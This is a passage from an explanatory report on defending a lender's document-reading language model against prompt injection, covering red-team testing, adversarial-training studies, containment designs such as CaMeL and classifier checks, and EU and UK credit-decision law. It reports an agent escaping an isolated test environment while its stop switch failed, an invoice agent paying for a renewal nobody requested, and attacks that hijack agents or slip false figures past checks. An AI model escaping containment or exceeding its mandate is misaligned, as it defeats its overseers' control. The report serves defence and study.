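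The lender should also test the switch itself. In an article on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, the Israeli news site ynet cites Reuters and Bloomberg reports that an OpenAI agent got online from a test environment meant to be isolated. Monitoring detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running for more than two hours.

### A test calendar for the lender

The calendar below is an example. A company whose agent can make payments would test more often, and one whose agent only summarises public documents could test less.

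| When | What the lender tests | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to software, instructions or settings | All permanent tests and 200 ordinary applications, on the copy | The engineer making the change |
| Before moving to an updated model | The same tests, plus an automated search at each text entry point | Testers |
| Before connecting a new tool or data source | At least one new scenario for each new way in | Testers and the engineer |
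| Within two working days of a relevant published attack | A version of the attack adapted to payslips or emails | Testers |
| Every week | A few permanent tests on the live service | Software, with a tester on call |
| Every month | A new automated search that revises its attacks | Testers |
| Every quarter | A two-day search by hand | Testers and a loan officer who knows forged documents |
| Every year | The whole system, including the stop switch | Outside testers |

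The weekly tests are mainly meant to catch changes the supplier hasn't announced. The quarterly search gives people time to look for routes that no program has been set up to try.

### When more attacks produce a weaker defence

A company that follows this cycle will soon have thousands of successful attacks, especially if a program generates them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection is better for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks until it learns to ignore them.

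He and colleagues ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 successful injections and succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded at least once on 33%. They then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful injections, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

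The comparison of the two copies used 40 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and three attack methods that were not used to train either copy. One method used fixed text, while the other two revised their text over about 250 attempts. In the worst of the three results for each copy, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

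He and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They also tried a second training method, imitation, in which the model learns to repeat the actions it took when the documents contained no attack. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks attackers hijacked in each setup. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed themselves.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
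|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger on both models, but it produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Only the first gap is big. The others are one or two tasks, and on Llama the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The results are good evidence that extra attacks don't always help, but weak evidence that they make the defence worse.

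He and his colleagues blame the result partly on repetition. An attacker that learns to fool the agent by pretending the user's task is finished will use that trick on task after task, and the model then trains on thousands of versions of it. Both attackers had incentives to vary their attacks, but the incentives measured differences in the text. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, acknowledges that attackers tend to exploit such incentives. RL-Hammer did so by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

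To test this explanation, He and colleagues listed the techniques each attacker had found at nine points in its training. A language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well each list explained one of the unseen attack methods. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two points. Nobody compared the grades with human judgements, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

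Other experiments support this. Damianakis and Psounis describe a result from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which researchers added generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Tava studied jailbreaks instead of injections and trained an attacker three times. By the end of each run, its attacks on any given goal were 61–63% as varied as at the start, while its success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

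### How PIPETTE rewards new techniques

PIPETTE's attacker earns extra for finding something new. A language model describes how each successful injection misled the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software then condenses the descriptions into 32 recurring techniques. For each new attack, a grader scores how well the known techniques explain it, from 0 to 1, and the attacker receives:

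extra reward = success × (1 − explanation score)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A reworded version of an old trick has an explanation score near 1, so it earns almost nothing extra. Strange text that doesn't work earns nothing. PIPETTE updates the list every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier technique.

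PIPETTE's attacker found 8,299 successful injections on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others, and its collections gave the best defence in all four set-ups. So a large collection isn't a bad sign in itself. Variety may not explain the whole improvement, because PIPETTE's attacker also practised on 12 tasks in each training step, while the other two practised on four.

PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, because standard adversarial training can make a model too cautious. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before imitation training on the attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith, and about 16% after it. PIPETTE trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

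It also gives feedback on individual tokens, which helps the model learn where it went wrong. The software calculates how likely the model would be to write each token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely in the first case earn a reward. With the full method, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B improved from 62% to 65%.

Against the stronger of the two methods that revise their attacks, PIPETTE cut the attack success rate from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama. But it also lowered the share of cases in which Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task while under this attack, from 97.5% to 90%.

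These rates also come from only 40 tasks, so a single hijack changes them by 2.5 percentage points. He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, therefore reads the figures as a stress test of known weak spots. The test was easy in other ways, because the attacking model was small and nobody adapted its instructions to PIPETTE's defences. He and colleagues also completed only one round of attack and training, so they could have missed weaknesses that the training created.

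The lender can't train its supplier's model this way, but it can ask the supplier how many attack techniques the training covered and how the model did against techniques left out of training. If the lender trains its own detector on payslip variants, it should check the same two things.

### Measuring whether the programme works

The number of successful attacks mostly measures how long a red-teaming program has been running. Help Net Security reports that Dreadnode's AI agent let one person run 674 attacks on Llama Scout in about three hours, with an 85% success rate. That rate is some evidence of how vulnerable Llama Scout is. But the agent used only three types of attack and five ways of transforming the text, so the number of attacks is little evidence of how thoroughly anyone tested the model.

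The number of new techniques is more informative. Suppose the lender's testers report 900 successful attacks in one quarter, using four techniques, one of them new. The next quarter they report 60, using seven techniques, three of them new. The lender learned more in the second quarter, even though the number of successful attacks fell by 93%. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from a real comparison by ASPIRE. A search that kept to what had already worked succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that explored succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

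A program that compares wording is a poor way to identify new techniques. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, points out that two attacks can look different to such a program simply because they have different goals. The study's own fixed list of techniques can't include new ones as they appear. A tester at the lender should read the attacks that don't fit any existing category, since these are the most likely to be new.

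Time to fix shows whether findings lead to changes. The lender should start the clock when somebody reports the attack and stop it when the held-back variants of the attack no longer work on the live service. If the clock stops when an engineer marks the problem as solved, people will have a reason to mark problems as solved too early. The lender should record the time to a temporary block separately. It should also report the age of the oldest serious finding still open, because the average can look good even when one finding has been open for a year.

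Recurrence is the share of fixed findings that later work again. If the lender fixes 20 findings in a year and three return, its recurrence rate is 15%. The engineers should investigate why each one returned. A rule may have blocked one wording of the attack and left the weakness in place, or a model update may have undone the fix.

A quarter with no new techniques is harder to interpret, because the system may have become more secure or the testers may have run out of ideas. The lender can check by having an engineer secretly add a known type of weakness to the test copy. If the testers find it, their failure to find anything else is somewhat reassuring. If they miss it, the lender needs better testers or better tools before it can trust the result.

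## Limiting what a hijacked system can do

The main objection to relying on red-teaming is that testers who find every planted weakness may still miss one that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming cannot show that no weaknesses remain, and even a test with no successful attacks only puts an upper limit on how common successful attacks are. Critics conclude that a company should expect some injection to succeed eventually and build the system so that the attacker gains little from it.

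### The case for containment and the developers' reply

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends limiting a language model's actions with ordinary software that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an outsider can trick it into misusing its privileges. They can usually fix such a program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". If a company can't tolerate the risk that remains with these limits in place, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

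OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks for language-model applications. It lists "excessive agency" as a separate risk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, cites this entry and describes the danger as approved abilities combining to produce an effect nobody intended.

Developers reply that training is working, but they don't rely on it alone. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5, with no added safeguards on either. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes combining training with filters, removing suspicious links, and asking the user to confirm actions. OpenAI warns in its guide that a model's advice should never be the only protection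 against something that must not happen automatically.

So the two sides mostly disagree about how much power to give an agent that attackers can still hijack in rare cases. The answer depends on how much harm one successful attack would do. The lender could tolerate an occasional flattering summary, but not an agent that emails out its customer records.

Structural limits also tend to hold up better when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked and had six rounds to improve. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, blocked every attack from a fixed list when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks got through. Revising the attacks barely raised their success rate against CaMeL, a design that restricts what untrusted text can influence. However, GPT-4o-mini is an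 old model that is easy to attack. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the revised attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time even with no defence, so CaMeL had little room to reduce that rate.

### Giving the agent less to misuse

The simplest limit is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI suggests asking what the most serious action is that the agent could complete without approval from a person or another system.

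Its guide gives an example without an attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for a renewal. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract. A spending limit wouldn't stop this, so the payment system would also have to check that each payment matches an approved invoice.

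OpenAI recommends placing such limits as close as possible to the effect they control, for example by having the payment system enforce the threshold instead of relying on the model to respect it. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly and work for only one task, so an attacker has less to steal.

David C passes on a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A loan applicant can't look up other applicants, so a model reading that applicant's payslip shouldn't be able to either.

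Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a more precise test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's list of three properties resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property is broader because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

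In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the customer's private details needs approval before it books anything. It also can't visit web addresses it has composed itself, since these could be used to leak data. In another, a research assistant can freely fill in forms on unfamiliar websites, but it works in a browser with none of the user's logins.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. At the lender, that would include a false income figure.

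### Separating the reader from the planner

Some tasks need all three properties. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting such an agent into two models. One plans the work and can use the tools, but never sees untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into CaMeL in 2025.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. CaMeL would handle it like this:

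1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It gives the chat messages to the reading model and asks for an email address.
3. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records where it came from and who may see it. The planning model doesn't see the answer.
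4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules and allows or refuses the action.

An instruction hidden in the channel can't add a step, such as sending Bob's files to a stranger, because the planning model has already written the program. It can only alter the value that the reading model returns, as Nikolaou and colleagues explain. An attacker could still replace Bob's address with another one, but a rule at the last step could refuse to send anything to an address that came from an untrusted message.

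CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. One of its rules forbids a money transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planning model how, and the model writes a new plan. Checking in advance avoids stopping halfway through a long task, but the check handles loops conservatively and can reject some safe plans.

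The separation can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The first agent fetched the data safely, and the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and also emailed the data to an outside address.

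In a larger test on five models, protecting each agent individually with CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still worked used this route between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the agents pass untrusted data through a separate channel that the next planning model can't read, and no attack succeeded. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

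Structural defences also have bugs. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter that can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted data helped determine it. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past a list of approved addresses by using a service on the list. Red teams should attack the limits as well as the model. When they break a limit, engineers can usually fix the faulty code permanently, but they can't do the same for a model's tendency to obey injected instructions.

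### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's main drawback is that agents finish less of their ordinary work. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

Most failures occurred because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If a file refers to a second file, an ordinary agent can open the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan allowed for it. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the plan continued without correcting for the substitution.

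Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, but on four of five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. By their figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 40 of 57 ordinary tasks without a defence and 23 with CaMeL. Attacks rarely succeeded against this model anyway, so only a company that couldn't tolerate a single successful attack would accept losing that much work.

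*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injections from incoming text. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases with CaMeL and 7.5% with PromptArmor, but the agent completed 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there were probably about 40 cases, and the two defenses may differ by only two successful attacks. PromptArmor seems to offer the better tradeoff here, but it might do much worse against an attacker who revised the injections, as PIGuard did.

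How much a defence lowers performance also depends on how predictable the work is. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those that the user's request seems to need, lowered the score on the main benchmark in AutoDojo by at most seven points. On a set of more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. The lender's document reading should be affected less because it is much more predictable: the system reads the same few fields from every payslip.

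Predictable tasks are also harder to hijack. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, and in 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document or web page said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the difference makes sense, because an agent following a to-do list can't easily tell which items its user wrote. The lender should therefore ask its model to fill in named fields rather than to "process this application".

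### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that preserves more of the agent's ability because the agent can still plan as it goes. Auto mode adds one check on the material the agent reads and another on what the agent is about to do.

The first check is a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning before the agent reads it. The second is a language model classifier that reviews any action with real potential for harm and can block it.

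The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If a file contains an instruction to send secret keys to a web address, that text can't directly influence the classifier, because the file isn't part of its input. The classifier has only the user's request, which was for something else, and the agent's attempt to send the keys. An attacker has to get past the probe, hijack the agent, and choose an action that looks like part of the user's request.

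These two checks were the safeguards used in Anthropic's browser test when Opus 5 had its zero result. The table compares results on the same 129 scenarios with and without the checks, for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts without the checks | Scenarios broken without the checks | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
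| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0 |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 fell from 3.7% to zero, but the first two rows are better evidence for the checks. Auto mode stopped nearly every attack even on models that attackers could otherwise hijack in about 30% of attempts. Most of that reduction probably didn't come from the probe, because in Anthropic's separate coding test, the probe alone lowered the success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.03% to 2.09%.

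Auto mode is a set of learned checks, not the kind of fixed limit that David C recommends, so an attacker could in principle find text that gets past all of it. The classifier also makes mistakes when there is no attacker. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, and the agent can usually find another way to do what was blocked.

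### Asking the user to confirm

A company can also have the agent ask its user before acting. Google's Gemini may ask before it deletes calendar events, and Meta's hypothetical travel assistant asks before paying a deposit. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. These actions are hard to undo or affect somebody outside the conversation. Reading a file or editing a draft doesn't usually justify an interruption.

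People become careless when they have to review too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and partway through replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

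Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic cites the experiment as a reason for making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, and engineers protecting their own company's systems might be more careful. Even so, they would have to be far more careful for routine clicking to be a dependable safeguard. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

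Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read requests that are rare and concern something they care about. It doesn't show that they notice danger, since rejecting a plan often just means preferring a different approach.

A company should therefore ask seldom and make each question specific. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the data or system involved, and the destination. "Send Maria Lopez's bank statements to an address not on her file" gives a loan officer a reason to stop, while "Allow email tool?" does not. It is better still to remove the need to ask, for example by letting the lender's software email applicants only at the address on their application. (Reviewing a decision about a person, such as a loan refusal, is a longer task with its own difficulties.)

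### The lender's document reader

The lender's language model has all three properties, so it breaks the Rule of Two. The lender can fix this by reducing the model to a document reader:

1. Software gives the reader one document and a fixed request. The reader has no tools and no notes from earlier cases.
2. The reader returns only typed fields. Monthly income must be a number, the pay date must be a date, and a missing document must be a code from a list.
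3. Ordinary software rejects anything of the wrong type, such as a sentence in the income field.
4. If a document is missing, the software sends a standard email to the applicant's address.
5. The default-risk model or a loan officer makes the decision. The reader has no way to approve a loan.

The employer's name needs particular care because a field that accepts any text can carry an instruction. If another language model later reads that field, the lender will have recreated the problem Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents. The software should accept only names that match an entry in the company register and send the rest to a person.

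The one-page summary has to change for the same reason. Software can build a plain summary from the fields, but it will omit information that doesn't fit any of them, such as a letter explaining that the applicant earned nothing for eight months because of illness. The reader could return a code for "letter of explanation", and a loan officer would then read the letter.

| What the attacker wants | With the original model | With the document reader |
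|---|---|---|
| Another customer's records | Possible by email | Blocked, since the reader can't look up records or send messages |
| A false rule that affects later cases | Possible through saved notes | Blocked, since the reader keeps no notes |
| A flattering summary | Possible | Blocked, except through false values in the fields |
| A monthly income of 5,100 instead of 2,100 | Possible | Still possible |

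The last attack still works because 5,100 has the right type and falls within a normal range. CaMeL would tag the number as coming from an untrusted document, but the lender can't refuse every figure with that tag, because it gets applicants' incomes from documents. A classifier like the one in auto mode would not flag the model's action, because the model was asked to fill in a form and is doing so. The same text might also mislead a second language model reading the payslip.

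The lender needs to compare the figure with a source the applicant can't write to. If the applicant's salary goes into a current account with the lender, the payment system has already recorded deposits of 2,100 a month. For other applicants, the lender could ask permission to get transactions directly from their bank, or contact the employer using details from the company register. An uploaded bank statement is weaker evidence, because the applicant could have altered it too. Deposit records would also expose an ordinary forged payslip.

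A cheaper check is to run a simple character-recognition program on a picture of the payslip. The program can't follow instructions or read invisible text, so it would output the printed 2,100. It would miss a forged payslip, where the false figure is the printed one.

Neither check should lead to an automatic refusal. An applicant may have two jobs, or have part of their salary paid into a partner's account, and the deposits will then be lower than the income they truthfully reported. The software should hold the application and show a loan officer both numbers and the original payslip.

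## What the law requires for credit and fraud decisions

The law requires human review mainly to protect applicants and customers from the lender's mistakes, whereas a loan officer who checks two income figures against the original payslip is protecting the lender from a bad loan. To comply, the lender needs to know what triggers each duty, whether human review must happen before the decision or only on request, and what it must tell the person affected. These rules differ between the EU, the UK and the US, and several changed during 2026.

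### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Although the article calls this a right, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats it as a ban. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a company can breach it even if nobody complains. The ban has three exceptions:

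- The company needs the automated decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same protections.

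The lender can therefore involve a person either before or after the applicant gets an answer. If a loan officer with real influence over the outcome decides the case beforehand, Article 22 does not apply. If the lender relies on the default-risk model alone, it needs one of the exceptions and must normally offer human review to anyone who asks for it afterwards.

Lawyers disagree about when a contract makes an automated decision "necessary". Under EU regulators' joint guidelines from 2018, which define the word narrowly, automation is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal by a less intrusive method. A lender with 50,000 applications a year has a better case for necessity than one with 500. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That proposal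 is separate from the changes to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, such as health data. An automated decision may use it only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under a suitable law. An applicant's letter explaining that illness kept them from working for eight months contains health data, which is another reason to have a loan officer read it instead of giving it to the model.

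The lender also has to tell applicants in advance that it makes automated decisions, roughly how they work and what the consequences may be. Applicants can ask for this information again later, and many disputes have been about how much detail they should get.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy credit scores, in Germany often from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. A woman known in the court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

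The CJEU disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time. The CJEU wanted to close a gap in the law. Without the ruling, a bureau could avoid the duty to explain by saying that the bank made the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

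The invented lender buys only records of debts and repayments from its bureau and calculates the score itself, so the ruling doesn't make the bureau a decision-maker. If the lender bought a finished score and refused almost everyone below a threshold, the bureau would also need an exception under Article 22.

The judgment concerned two companies, but its reasoning also poses a problem for a lender whose own officers follow whatever the score recommends. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". If the officers approve 2 of every 100 applicants whom the model would refuse, an outsider could reasonably conclude that the model's output determines the decision. But officers might also rarely override the model because it is usually right, so the lender should keep records of what they examined and why they agreed.

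### What the lender has to explain

In the leading case on explanations of automated decisions, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the full judgment, published by the free online law library BAILII, the information the agency sent her indicated very good credit standing, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

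An expert appointed by an Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it had given the customer on each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. In the ruling summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU instead required a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The CJEU suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

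If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The lender might write to a refused applicant: "We recorded your monthly income as 2,100. With the same debts and an income of 2,400, we would have approved the loan." An applicant who really earns 3,100 would see that the recorded income was wrong. But this safeguard works only for errors that hurt the applicant. Someone who used hidden text to raise their recorded income to 5,100 gets the loan and has no reason to complain. A dishonest applicant could also learn from the letter what income to claim next time, which is another reason to check incomes independently.

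### The Hamburg fine

On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company. The company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, according to the announcement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its legal duties to inform them and answer their requests.

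The authority announced the fine for that failure to explain, not for automating the decisions, refusing good customers or lacking human reviewers. Its announcement cites no article number, but it describes a duty to provide meaningful information about the logic of the decision when someone asks, which matches Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Law firm Clyde & Co's commentary, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), also attributes the fine to a failure to fulfil GDPR obligations adequately.

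The company cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve its process, for which the authority substantially reduced the fine. The company accepted the penalty.

Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI) had fined a bank €300,000 in a similar case two years earlier. Its *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) says the fine was for a lack of transparency about an automated refusal of a credit card. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and notes that the customer had a good credit history and a high income. It lists three provisions: the general duty of transparency, the right to information about the logic, and the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

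A lender with human reviewers can still commit the Hamburg company's breach if none of them can explain why the software refused someone. The lender in the example should save the data used, the score, the model's version and the main reasons with every refusal, because an engineer may have replaced the model by the time a customer asks. A tester can check the process by applying under an invented name, getting refused and asking why.

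### A broader right for borrowers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to human intervention that covers more loan decisions than Article 22. The right applies when a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer uses the resulting score to make the final decision.

A consumer may ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. The consumer may also give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender has to tell consumers about these rights. If it rejects an application, it must say so without delay and, where relevant, disclose that it used automated processing.

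EU countries had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A directive takes effect through national law, so the lender has to check the version in each country where it lends. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000. It doesn't require anyone to review a refusal before the applicant receives it, and it doesn't cover a frozen current account.

### The AI Act and credit scoring

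The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use, and it classifies those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A lender using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

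These duties don't require a person to review every loan refusal. The act requires two people to separately confirm the result for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, but has no similar rule for credit.

The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for credit assessment as 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators delayed the start because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay if the standards are late again.

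Private companies' systems already in use before that date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The lender's current default-risk model could therefore stay outside the rules for years, which gives the lender a reason to keep it even if a new model would make fewer mistakes.

### Why Article 22 can still cover fraud systems

The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, so the lender's payment-fraud model isn't high-risk just because it handles financial data. The exclusion doesn't change what the GDPR requires.

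The AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, while Article 22 applies according to how a particular decision affects a person. If the fraud model freezes a current account the day before rent is due, the customer may be unable to pay the landlord or buy food. That customer has a strong argument that the effect is significant, however the AI Act classifies the system. Blocking one payment until the customer confirms it on a phone usually has a much smaller effect.

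The GDPR's introduction supports the reading that Article 22 can cover fraud decisions. It gives fraud monitoring as an example of automated decision-making that EU or national law may authorise. Legislators would have had little reason to mention authorising it if Article 22 never applied.

To freeze accounts automatically, the lender would have to show that this is necessary to perform the account contract, or identify a law that authorises it and protects the customer. A general duty to watch for fraud may not be enough, since a company can meet that duty and still have a person decide on a freeze.

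EU payment rules also require a bank that blocks a card or another payment instrument because it suspects fraud to tell the customer why, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. The duty does not apply if an explanation would compromise security or if another law forbids it. Money-laundering law often forbids it, because a warning could help a criminal move the money.

From July 2027, the EU's money-laundering regulation will require earlier human involvement in some of these cases. A company may use automation in its customer checks, but a decision to refuse or end a business relationship based on those checks will need meaningful human intervention. Customers will generally be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it. These rights won't extend to reports of suspected crime. The lender will therefore have to treat closing an account over suspected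 money laundering differently from temporarily blocking a card.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can make solely automated decisions with significant effects even if they don't fit one of the old exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it must provide safeguards that let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

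The act still limits automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. It also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. That list includes preventing and detecting crime, so a lender might be tempted to rely on it for a fraud model. To freeze accounts automatically, the lender needs a different legal basis, such as its contract with the customer or an ordinary legitimate interest weighed against the customer's rights.

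Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls the change a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The old rule still applies to decisions made before February. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes this change, together with looser rules on reusing data, as the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

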